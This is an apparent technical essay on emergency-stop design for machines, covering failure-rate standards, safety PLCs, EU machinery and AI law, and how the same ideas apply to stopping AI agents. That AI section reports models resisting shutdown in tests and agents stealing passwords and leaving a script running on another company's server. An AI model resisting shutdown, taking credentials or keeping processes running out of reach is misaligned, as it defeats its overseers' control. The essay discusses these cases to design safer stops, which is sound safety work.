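If each channel has a one in a thousand chance of failing and the channels fail independently, both fail together one time in a million. If 2% of failures have a shared cause, the figure rises to about 21 in a million, and at 10% it is about 101. Adding the second channel then cuts the stop's chance of failure by a factor of about ten, rather than the thousand that independent channels would give. Hauke and colleagues conclude that a second channel loses almost all its benefit when 10% or more of failures have a shared cause.

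Because *β* is hard to estimate, the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist of eight measures worth 100 points. For example, separating the channels' signal paths earns 15 points, and using different technologies earns 20. Protection against overload earns 15, since a large surge could weld both contactors at once. A two-channel design needs at least 65 points, which the standard treats as equivalent to a *β* of 2%.

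The score is a rough guide. Hauke and colleagues' emergency stop circuit gets 70 points without using different technologies, although both its channels start at the same button. A designer could therefore pass the checklist and still overlook a loose contact block, which pressing the button regularly would reveal.

### Why chance matters

This method assumes that parts fail by chance, through wear or because of a design mistake. The machine doesn't respond to the prospect of being stopped, so a contactor won't weld shut because a worker is about to press the button. Workers may respond to the machine, though, for instance by removing an inconvenient guard.

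Much of the circuit's protection depends on the assumption that faults happen by chance. Two unrelated faults rarely occur together, so a second channel adds a lot of safety. A successful test is also good evidence that the button will work tomorrow. But an opponent who wants the stop to fail can damage both channels together, leave them alone during the test and choose the worst moment to act. The failure-rate calculations that engineers use for machine controls are little help in estimating how likely that is.

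### Human attackers in the 2023 Regulation

Section 1.1.9 of the new Machinery Regulation, "Protection against corruption", deals with part of this problem. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. For example, a maintenance company that connects to the conveyor over the internet must not be able to start the belt while someone is cleaning it.

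The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed and must record any change to its software or configuration. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must be available to the authorities for five years after each upload. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

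A hard-wired emergency stop resists many remote attacks, because nobody can close an open contact over the internet. But an attacker might make the stop less effective by increasing the belt's speed. At double the speed, the conveyor described earlier travels more than three times as far before it stops. The belt could then draw in a worker's arm even if the button and both contactors worked. A manufacturer that relies on a speed limit to keep the stopping distance short should therefore protect the limit as well as the stop.

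The rules on corruption cover people who interfere with a machine. The Regulation separately prohibits a machine from changing its own settings in potentially dangerous ways, but it does not require designers to plan for a machine that works against its own emergency stop.

### Independence for an AI model

AI developers may not be able to make the same assumption. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Whatever the reason, this creates a difficulty for designers, because pressing stop does not make a chance failure more likely, but it may prompt a model to interfere.

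For a hosted model, the first requirement is that the program that stops the model run on separate hardware from the servers it has to stop. If thousands of runaway agents overload shared servers, the stop command could wait in a queue behind their work. The network for switching servers off should also be separate, so staff can use it when the main network fails.

The stop also needs separate credentials, because agents can steal passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If an ordinary administrator can cancel a stop, an agent with that administrator's password can too. The keys to the stop should therefore be kept where the agents' servers cannot read them.

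The machinery rule on several control positions suggests granting permission to stop an AI system separately from permission to restart it. Many employees could hold a key that suspends a single agent, while only a few could let it resume. A key that shuts down the whole model needs tighter control, because someone might misuse it to cut off every customer.

Having separate staff decide when to stop would protect against a different shared cause of failure. If the manager of a test also decides whether to halt it, the wish to finish on time can affect both how the test is run and whether it is halted. People with no stake in OpenAI's test might have halted it after the alert of 27 June, but they could also have made the same mistake as the staff who let it continue. It is harder to verify that staff are independent than that a stop has a separate cable.

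The model should have no access to the stop path, so it should not be able to send commands to the shutdown program, change the program's code or read its keys. Direct access is fairly easy to deny, but a company may also use the model to write the shutdown program or to sort the alerts that prompt staff to use it. An error in the model could then affect both the agent's work and the means of stopping it, much as a loose contact block affects both channels of an emergency stop button.

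Using a different model for these jobs may help. In Hauke and colleagues' main example, a paper-cutting machine, the two channels use different kinds of chip so that one design error is unlikely to disable both. Two AI models are probably less independent than those chips, since developers often train models on similar data and both may miss the same warning signs.

An agent's stop could also work like the conveyor's circuit, in which a broken wire stops the belt. The agent's access could expire every few minutes unless a separate stop service renewed it, so the agent would lose access if that service crashed. But a fault in the stop service would then interrupt customers' work even if their agents were behaving well.

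The provider needs feedback too. A "stop command received" message does not prove the agent has stopped. The gateway that handles the agent's tool calls could check whether the calls have ended and, if not, trigger a wider stop, such as disconnecting the server. This copies the arrangement in which a stuck contactor causes the circuit breaker to trip.

### Whether an outside stop needs the model's cooperation

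A stop outside a model's reach does not need the model's cooperation, so it can work even if the model tries to interfere with shutdown. A power switch is one example, because a chip without electricity cannot run a model, however the model was trained. The same holds for a gateway that blocks every tool call an agent makes, provided the agent has no way around it. This is a strong argument for building the stop outside the model instead of relying on training the model to accept shutdown.

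With a gentler stop, however, the agent may have to finish or undo its current step itself, as in the example of the hospital appointments. A clean stop then depends on the agent's cooperation. If the agent does not cooperate, the outside time limit still ends the run, but some data may be lost.

The reply also holds only if everything dangerous is still connected to the switch. A conveyor's motor stays in place, but an agent with stolen passwords may be able to start a program on another company's server. For example, switching off OpenAI's servers would not have removed the script that an agent left at Hugging Face.

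Someone must also decide to use the stop. Staff who rely on an agent's own account of its work may act too late, because that account may omit the step that did the damage. Records from the gateway are better evidence because the agent does not write them. Even a fully independent switch would have prevented little of the harm in July unless OpenAI's staff had used it sooner.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government respond only after a system had interfered with a shutdown. Machine testing can look for weaknesses in the stop beforehand. Hauke and colleagues describe engineers introducing faults into a prototype, such as a relay that no longer switches, and comparing the result with the specified safe response. An AI provider could give testers the passwords and tools that an agent might plausibly obtain, then have them try to block, delay or reverse a stop. California's proposed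 shutdown demonstration would be much stronger evidence if it included such a test.

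## How software was admitted into stop circuits

On many modern conveyors, a program reads the emergency stop button and opens the contactors that disconnect the motor. In the 1990s, the main electrical standards for machines prohibited this for a category 0 emergency stop, which cuts the power at once. The standards dropped the ban between 2002 and 2005, after engineers had agreed on how to judge whether a safety program was dependable enough.

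### The hardwired rule

NFPA 79, from the National Fire Protection Association, is the American standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines. Its 1997 edition required a category 0 emergency stop to have "only hardwired electromechanical components", such as buttons, relays and contactors joined by their own wires (NFPA, 1997). The stop could not depend on electronic logic or on commands sent over a network. In a category 1 stop, electronics could control the braking, but an electromechanical part had to cut the power at the end. A drive's safe torque off function would not have qualified, because it blocks the motor's current electronically.

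The international standard, IEC 60204-1, had much the same restriction in its fourth edition, which IEC (1997) published in October of that year.

The rule mainly kept out the programmable logic controller, or PLC, an industrial computer that reads buttons and sensors and switches motors on and off. Control Design's *Machine Safety Update* gives two reasons why industry was slow to use PLCs for safety. Solid-state parts fail in ways that are hard to anticipate unless the device monitors itself closely. For example, a transistor can fail in the "on" state and keep the motor running, whereas a relay normally releases when it loses current. Companies also had weak control over who could edit a PLC's program and which version a machine was using.

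The next edition of NFPA 79, NFPA's *Electrical Standard for Industrial Machinery*, came out on 19 July 2002. It accepted safety PLCs and safety networks if the equipment was listed, meaning that a testing body had approved it for safety use. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) traces the change to technology that European companies had developed over the previous decade. IEC 60204-1 dropped its own ban in the 2005 edition. Its current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2021.

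The manufacturer Omron reads IEC 60204-1 as still ruling out a safety circuit that relies on an ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC) alone, because safety functions need proven circuits and parts.

American machine builders were slow to use software in stop circuits after the rules allowed it. A year after the change, Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) found that US customers still tended to specify hardwired circuits. Supporters of the change, several of whom worked for companies that sold safety controllers, expected less wiring, quicker fault-finding and easier changes to a production line. The ease of making changes also worried people. Tom Tomack, an engineer at a maker of packaging machines, tended to stay with relays, partly because nobody could alter a relay circuit from outside. Neither side offered accident figures. Seven years after the change, Plant Engineering's *All That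 Wire & Is It Safer?* put the number of safety PLCs in use in America at only "hundreds".

### Target failure rates

Three standards replaced the hardwired rule. IEC 61508, whose software part first appeared in 1998, covers electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 62061, from 2005, applies the same approach to machines. The 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1 also covers machines, including their hydraulic and mechanical controls. Its predecessor, EN 954-1, had sorted control systems by their structure and behaviour when a part failed, but did not give a failure rate.

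ISO defines five performance levels by the probability that a safety function will fail dangerously in any hour of operation. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the machine running after someone pressed the button.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
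| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The failure rate covers the whole chain, from the button through the logic to the contactors. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SIL), in which a higher number means a lower failure rate. Leuze says that the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c for an emergency stop, and that a single channel may be enough to reach it.

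Britain voted against the 2006 edition of ISO 13849-1. The British committee feared that designers would use the standard to build complex programmable systems that were not safe enough for their purpose. The British foreword therefore recommended the standard mainly for simple controls, and IEC 62061 for complex ones until the ISO and IEC committees explained how the two standards fitted together.

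### From a button's tested life to a performance level

Manufacturers test switches by operating a batch until parts fail. *B*₁₀D is the number of operations by which 10% of the batch has failed dangerously. If staff press a conveyor's stop button once on each of 250 working days a year, and the button has a hypothetical *B*₁₀D of 100,000, 10% of such buttons will have failed dangerously after 400 years.

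The standard assumes that the failure rate stays constant during the button's useful life. The chance of failure by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the mean time to dangerous failure. Setting this to 0.1 gives *t*/*M* ≈ 0.105, which the standard rounds to 0.1. With *n* operations a year,

*M* = *B*₁₀D / (0.1 × *n*) = 100,000 / (0.1 × 250) = 4,000 years

No button will last that long. The figure means a company with 4,000 such buttons in use should expect about one dangerous failure a year.

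In the simplest circuit, the button interrupts the current to one contactor. If the belt starts 100 times a day, or 25,000 times a year, and the contactor's *B*₁₀D is a million, its mean time to dangerous failure is 400 years. Either part can defeat the stop, so their rates add up:

1/4,000 + 1/400 = 0.00275 failures a year

Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, which falls within level d. However, ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time for a single untested channel at 100 years, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, so this circuit gets level c. The cap stops a designer from using good component data to avoid fitting a second channel. Levels d and e generally need a design with tests or a second channel, such as the circuit with two contactors and a monitoring relay.

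The result also depends on how people use the machine. If workers use the emergency stop button for every stop, they press it 25,000 times a year, and its mean time to dangerous failure falls to 40 years. The circuit's dangerous failure rate rises to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is performance level b, below the minimum. The company should also replace the button after four years, when 10% of such buttons would be expected to have failed dangerously.

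### Why software has no wear-out rate

This calculation works because contacts burn and springs weaken. A program doesn't wear out, so any mistake in it was there on the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur.

A program might record each press of the stop button in a counter that can hold numbers only up to 65,535, and crash at the 65,536th press. The mistake would have no effect before then, but every machine running the program would fail at that press. A second processor running an identical copy would crash at the same moment, so in the terms used for two-channel circuits, a programming mistake is a common cause failure with a *β* of 100%.

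Testing alone can't make up for this. Even if failures arrived at random, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one machine, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. A hundred machines could log those hours in about three and a half years, but the result would count only if they met the same conditions as future machines and nobody changed the program in the meantime.

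The standards therefore use two kinds of evidence. Hardware has to meet a target failure rate. Software has to come from a controlled development process, and the process gets stricter as the required safety level rises. In its standard for safety software, IEC (2010) covers later modifications and the tools that programmers use as well as the program itself. For the conveyor, the steps would look roughly like this:

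1. Engineers write down what the program must do, for example open both contactors within 50 milliseconds of either channel losing current.
2. They divide the program into small modules and test each one, then test the modules together and on the real controller.
3. Someone checks the finished program against the original requirements, including what it does when a wire breaks.
4. If anyone later changes the program, they work out which parts the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

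This process does not produce a failure rate for the software. Engineers judge, plausibly, that stricter methods leave fewer dangerous mistakes, but nobody can calculate from test records that a program will fail once in a million hours. Performance level d for a programmable stop therefore combines a calculated figure for the hardware with a judgement about the software.

### Inside a safety PLC

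A safety PLC is built so that most of its own faults stop the machine. JEMA, a Japanese industry association, lists redundant hardware, self-diagnosis and duplicated processing of the user's program among the features of these controllers. When someone presses the conveyor's stop button, a typical safety PLC reads the button's two contacts separately. It processes the stop program twice, often on two processors, and compares the results. If the results differ, or if a processor fails to finish on time, the controller switches its outputs off. Off is the defined safe output because it opens the contactors.

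The outputs need checking too, since a transistor stuck in the "on" state would hold a contactor closed. A safety PLC's output circuit therefore usually contains more than one device that can interrupt the current, according to Control Design. Many controllers also switch each output off for a fraction of a millisecond at regular intervals. The interruption is too short for the contactor to release but long enough to show that the transistor can still switch off.

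Comparing the outputs of two processors would not reveal that a programmer had mistakenly programmed the controller to disregard input from the stop button during cleaning, because both processors would produce the same wrong result. Safety PLCs reduce the chance of such mistakes by restricting the programming language. The programmer usually connects ready-made, certified blocks, such as one for a two-channel emergency stop, and can't use features that make a program's behaviour hard to predict.

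A password and a checksum protect the finished program. The checksum is a number calculated from the program's contents, so a change in the checksum means the program has changed. Tammy Forman, a safety engineer at DaimlerChrysler, told Control Design that companies should not rely on passwords alone.

Newer controllers often run the safety program on the same computer as the ordinary program that sets a conveyor belt's speed. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition of the software standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, has an annex on keeping such programs from interfering with each other. The ordinary program must not be able to overwrite the safety program's memory or use up the processor time the safety program needs.

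An AI provider could use most of these methods for the program that shuts down its models, because engineers can specify what that program must do, such as cancel an agent's access within two seconds. But providers may change their main software many times a day, and repeating the safety tests after each change would be slow. This is another reason to keep the shutdown program separate, and a reason to keep it small.

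### Learned models inside the stop function

Suppose the conveyor's maker replaces the light curtain with a camera and an AI model trained to recognise hands near the drum. The model now controls when the belt stops, so it is part of a safety function. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes this use of AI from conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment.

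The safety PLC's hardware could still meet its target failure rate while running the model, but the requirements for the development process would be harder to meet. Nobody can fully specify what a hand looks like in every glove and light, and engineers can't test a single weight separately because it has no task of its own. Like programming mistakes, the model's errors occur in every copy, but engineers usually can't trace them to a line of code and correct it.

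Statistical testing provides limited assurance. If the model recognises all of 10,000 varied hands, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 10,000. If a hand comes near the drum once an hour, that allows up to 3 × 10⁻⁴ missed hands an hour, a hundred times the upper limit for performance level c. To show with the same confidence that the model meets that limit, testers would need a million varied hands without a miss, and a new type of glove might invalidate the result. Performance level calculations formally concern hardware failures, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but a missed hand can cause the same injury as a hardware failure.

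TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which they can identify. For class III, they cannot yet identify sufficient methods. A small decision tree that engineers can read line by line might belong in class I, while a large language model would presumably be class III.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is due to adopt this classification. The draft scope published by the British standards body BSI applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a newer specification on AI and functional safety. Class III appears only in a note, which allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. Under the draft, a designer could claim a level for the chips that run a class III model but not for the model's decisions. Voting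 on one part of the edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TR 5469 only describes risks and methods, whereas DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part of TS 22440, which is still a project, as a set of requirements. Two more parts will contain guidance and examples. In principle, some learned models could therefore be admitted into stop circuits as PLCs were, but the equivalent of the 1998 software standard is only now being written, and it may never cover the largest models.

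### A conventional stop around a learned model

The other arrangement keeps the learned model out of the stop circuit. For example, an AI model might steer a robot arm that stacks crates, while a light curtain and two contactors stop the arm when someone steps too close. They work whatever the model does, so engineers can assess the stop under existing standards without certifying the model.

For a hosted agent, the equivalent is a gateway with fixed rules, such as the €500 payment limit or a cap of 200 actions per run. Engineers can specify, review and test these rules as they would those in a safety PLC.

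The rules are limited by what they can measure. A light curtain can stop a robot arm without any information about why the arm is moving, because a body in the beam is a good enough sign of danger. Many of an agent's harmful actions have no such sign. An email that gives away a trade secret may have the same length, format and recipient as a harmless one, and only another learned model is likely to detect the difference.

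A provider could add a learned monitor that is allowed to trigger a stop but not to prevent or release one. If the monitor misses something, the fixed rules still apply, and if it raises a false alarm, a customer loses some work. The provider should not count the monitor when claiming that its stop meets a required level, at least until there are standards for judging learned monitors. A stop mandate could likewise require a conventional stop that works without any learned model and treat learned monitors as an extra.

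TR 5469 also covers AI that helps to design safety functions, for example a model that writes a shutdown program. IEC 61508 has rules for programming tools such as compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. A compiler normally produces the same instructions from the same code every time, whereas a language model may write a different program on each attempt. Engineers can still read and test that program as they would one written by a person.

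## Learning machines and software safety components in the 2023 Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells only software can be the manufacturer of a safety component under EU machinery law. The 2023 Machinery Regulation also sets rules for machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning, which the 2006 Directive did not mention.

### When software is a safety component

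Article 3(3) of the EU Regulation defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software" that meets four conditions. It is meant to carry out a safety function, a company supplies it separately from the machine, its failure endangers people, and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The table applies three of these conditions to products that a conveyor maker might buy.

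| Product | Safety function? | Sold separately? | Can the belt run without it? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that spots hands near the drum in camera images and stops the belt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motor drive with built-in safe torque off | Yes | Yes | No, but an ordinary drive would do | Yes |
| AI service that sets the belt's speed to clear backlogs | No | Yes | Yes | No |

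If the conveyor maker writes the hand-detection program itself and builds it in, the program is part of the conveyor, which must meet the safety requirements as a whole. The program is not a safety component, because nobody sells it separately.

The speed-setting service could still injure someone by running the belt too fast. The conveyor maker has to deal with that danger, for example by putting a speed limit in the safety controller that the service cannot change.

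These rules also apply to safety software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. The company must assess the risks, prepare a technical file and declare that the product conforms. If the CE mark cannot go on the product, it goes on the packaging and the accompanying documents. The company must keep the file for at least ten years, and authorities can request the source code if they need it to check compliance.

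### A model that moves nothing

Machinery under the Regulation must have at least one moving part, so an AI model on its own does not qualify, though a robot arm missing only its software does. The Regulation covers a model only when a manufacturer builds it into a machine or a company sells it as a safety component for one.

A program that shuts down a hosted chatbot model fits neither case. It may do much the same job as an emergency stop button, but a safety component must belong to a product the Regulation covers, and a chatbot is not one.

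### Outside assessment of learned safety functions

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but Annex I, Part A, makes an exception for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for machines with such safety systems built in. A notified body must assess these. Notified bodies are testing or certification organisations authorised by a member state. For a machine, the assessment covers only the learned system, so a conveyor with a built-in hand detector would not need outside approval for its frame or motor.

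The manufacturer can choose one of three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a sample of the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that later units match it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it examines each machine individually. The first procedure suits a model whose weights stay fixed, but a model that keeps learning would soon differ from the sample.

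Conventional safety software usually faces a lighter assessment, which its maker can carry out without a notified body. If the software falls into a category in Part B of the same annex, such as logic units for safety functions or devices that detect people, the maker can do this only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### Control systems that learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III adds three duties for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. These duties cover more machines than Part A does, because the learning does not have to involve a safety function. For example, they would apply to a crate-stacking robot that gradually learns faster ways to move its arm.

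The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The stacking robot may find a shorter path between two pallets, but it must not reach over the fence or throw crates. The Regulation does not specify how to ensure this, so a manufacturer could use a conventional safety controller that stops the arm at a fixed boundary.

Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. The data may be used only to demonstrate conformity in response to a reasoned request from a national authority. The storage needed depends heavily on what counts as data on a decision. A camera that checks 30 images a second makes about 946 million decisions a year. Storing only the time and result of each, at 100 bytes per decision, takes about 95 gigabytes, while storing every image at 100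 kilobytes takes about 95 terabytes. If the detector had missed a hand, an investigator would learn little from the time and result alone, because they would not show what was in front of the camera.

The third duty is that it must be "possible at all times to correct the machinery" so that it stays inherently safe. Correcting a machine is different from stopping it. If the stacking robot has learned to swing crates close to a packing station, an emergency stop halts the arm, but the robot may do the same thing after a restart unless someone removes the learned behaviour, perhaps by restoring an earlier version of the program. The Regulation does not specify who must be able to do this or how quickly. AI stop mandates could usefully include a duty to make correction possible, since a provider that stops a faulty model will often want to put it back into service.

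Other provisions in practice require the manufacturer to set bounds within which anything the machine learns is still safe. As part of its risk assessment, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions and cover the hazards it can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

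Where relevant, a learning machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators, along with the reasons for them. This could make an emergency stop more useful, because a worker who knows that a robot arm is about to turn left may notice a wrong movement sooner.

All these requirements are mandatory under the Regulation, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to fully meet the objectives of a requirement, the machine must come as close to them as possible.

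### Whether a frozen model counts

The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term might cover only models that keep learning in use, or also models whose weights the developer freezes before sale. Most deployed models have frozen weights, and a hand detector probably would too.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, because a frozen model's behaviour no longer evolves. The risk assessment rule also favours this reading, because it treats evolution as happening during the machine's life and requires the manufacturer to foresee it at the time of sale.

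Pierrick Balaire argues for the broad reading in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (Cristal Standards, 2025). He thinks frozen models count because their behaviour comes from learning and is hard to predict even after the learning stops. He refers to expert interpretations without identifying them. The article also promotes conformity and AI assurance services from the certification company Intertek, which would presumably get more work if the broad reading prevailed.

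A better argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one would leave two categories in Part A almost empty. The narrow reading covers only detectors that retrain themselves on the job. Few manufacturers would let a hand detector do that, because the Regulation forbids a machine to change its own rules in potentially dangerous ways. Legislators are unlikely to have reserved their strictest assessment for products that hardly anyone would make.

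Neither reading is clearly right. The choice may matter little for a hand detector sold separately, because devices that detect people are in Part B anyway. Until harmonised standards cover learned detectors, the seller would need a notified body on either reading. The choice matters more for a detector that a conveyor maker builds into its own product, because on the narrow reading the maker could apparently assess a frozen detector itself.

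### Industry's request for a delay

In September 2025, several industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the outside assessment of learned safety functions. Their paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), proposed waiting at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the Regulation had settled which functions count as learned. The associations argued that this definition affects how engineers design a machine's control system. A manufacturer that guessed wrong might have to redesign much more than a single component.

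The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. It argued that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, so the postponement might have no fixed end. Notified bodies also do not need harmonised standards to start work, because accreditors can instead check their procedures and staff competence and have them demonstrate their methods on test models. ETUC also warned that buyers would find it almost impossible to tell machines that met the new requirements from those sold under the old ones.

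ETUC's weakest claim is that the Regulation already defines the requirements clearly enough. A manufacturer of a frozen detector cannot tell from Annex I whether it needs a notified body. But ETUC's objection to an open-ended delay is strong, because a manufacturer in doubt can go to a notified body anyway. That takes time and money but avoids the risk of selling an unlawful machine.

The request failed. In later papers, including CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the associations asked only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules. The Commission did not expect to grant that either, according to the draft minutes of the April meeting, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The minutes also describe a concession that should reduce the cost for some manufacturers. A company with a valid certificate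 under the old Directive can get a supplementary one covering only AI safety, without repeating the whole examination.

The official guide to the regulation is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but none of them covers learned safety functions. In October, the group of editors had not yet fully approved the draft on that subject. Manufacturers may therefore have to start complying in January without an official interpretation. Any interpretation published later will not be binding, so a court could read the term differently.

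### Updates and substantial modification

A new program can make an existing machine more dangerous without anyone touching its hardware. The Regulation therefore includes changes by digital means in its definition of a substantial modification. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
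- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a contractor installs software that doubles the parcel conveyor's speed. The modification is substantial if the longer stopping distance means that workers now need a light curtain wired into the safety controller, but it may not be if the mesh cover already keeps everyone away from the drum. The contractor must examine the hazards to know which case applies, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the new definitions will require people who modify machinery to assess the risk.

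Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. The contractor would have to reassess the conveyor's conformity and declare, on its own responsibility, that the conveyor complies. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who are treated as manufacturers if they change a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

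An update that the original manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, so the manufacturer remains responsible for the machine. The manufacturer probably also remains responsible if a machine learns dangerous behaviour by itself, because nobody has carried out a modification and the manufacturer had a duty to prevent such changes.

The definition works less well for retraining. Suppose the depot retrains its hand detector on its own images, and the detector starts to miss hands in dark gloves. The risk has increased, but the remedy may be more training instead of a new guard or protective device. Read literally, the definition would not treat the retraining as a substantial modification, and the depot would not become the manufacturer. Customers often adapt general-purpose AI models in the same way. A stop mandate that used this definition could miss a customer who trained a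 model to ignore its limits, so it would be better to treat a modification as substantial whenever it increases the risk.

### AI Act duties in machinery law

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, most of the Act does not apply, and the product law must include equivalent requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, mainly to avoid overlapping rules.

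The Commission must now add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They include risk management, data quality, human oversight, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission will add them through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

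The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. AI in a product falls into that class only if, among other conditions, the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" could therefore also affect whether human oversight is required. If a conveyor maker may assess its built-in frozen detector itself, the new requirements might not apply to the detector.

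The AI Act also uses "safety component" differently, since it doesn't require the component to be sold separately. The built-in detector is a safety component under the Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. Even the speed-setting service might be one under the Act. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

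Human oversight rules for machines need careful drafting. If someone used the stop required by Article 14 of the AI Act to halt the hand detector while the belt kept running, workers would lose their protection. The Machinery Regulation would already prevent this, because it requires protective devices to either remain fully effective or give a stop command. The Commission could combine the two rules so that halting the detector also stops the belt. This would give the Act's undefined term "safe state" a concrete meaning, at least for this kind of AI.

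The list of provisions that the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over omits Article 25 of the Act. Under that article, another company can become responsible for a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it. The original provider must then tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give it technical access for testing. Without this article, a contractor that retrained a conveyor's detector could become its manufacturer without any right under these rules to the information it needed to assess the model.

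Machine builders had wanted the move to Section B. The German industry association VDMA insisted on it during the negotiations and warned that a halfway solution might cause more confusion. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy reports that industry received the final law well.

Manufacturers could still have little time to prepare. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission has to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers might then have only four months between its adoption and the date it applies.

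The Machinery Regulation starts to apply about 18 months before that deadline. Unless the Commission acts early, AI in machines will be subject during that period to the Regulation's existing rules on emergency stops and self-evolving behaviour, but not to the AI Act's human oversight requirement. Once the new duties apply, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until machinery-specific standards are available. The first detailed rules for overseeing AI in a conveyor could therefore come from the AI Act's draft standard on human oversight.

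## Resetting and restarting after a stop

Releasing an emergency stop button resets the stop but must not restart the machine. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, disengaging the device "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting", so someone has to give a separate start command.

The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 allowed a reset only by hand and only on the device itself, so if two people had pressed two buttons, someone had to release both before the machine could run. Under the same edition, the person resetting a pull cord should be able to see its whole length, because the trouble may be anywhere along it. Where that is impracticable, the instructions should tell staff to walk the full length and find out why someone pulled the cord before resetting it.

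### A worker inside the fence

Suppose a crate-stacking robot works inside a fence, and a worker has gone in through the gate to free a jammed crate. The robot starts to move, and a colleague outside presses the emergency stop. The arm halts while the worker is behind a pallet, where no one at the control panel can see them.

1. The button latches. Otherwise the sorting program's next start signal could move the arm as soon as the colleague let go.
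2. Staff look for the cause. Perhaps the gate's switch has failed, which let the robot run with the gate open. If they skip this step, the same thing can happen to the next person who goes in.
3. Someone releases the button where the colleague pressed it. A supervisor in an office cannot clear the stop from a screen. Whoever clears it has to come to the fence, and may then see the worker or hear him shout.
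4. Someone gives a separate start command. If a passer-by pulls the button out because it looks stuck, the arm stays still.

A careless person could still do all four with the worker inside. The Regulation therefore requires either that the operator be able to check from the control position that nobody is in danger, or that the control system prevent a start while anyone is in danger. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. If part of the fenced area can't be seen from outside, designers sometimes fit two reset buttons. The worker presses the first inside, where the hidden part is visible, then leaves, shuts the gate and presses the second within a set time.

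### Why the belt stays still when the power returns

In a simple conveyor, one extra contact prevents a reset from restarting the belt. Pressing the start button sends current through the coil of the contactor, which closes and connects the motor. One of the contactor's own contacts, the holding contact, then carries the coil's current, so the belt keeps running after the operator lets go. An emergency stop interrupts that current, and the contactor and its holding contact open. Releasing the stop button closes the circuit at the button, but the holding contact stays open, so the belt doesn't move until someone presses start.

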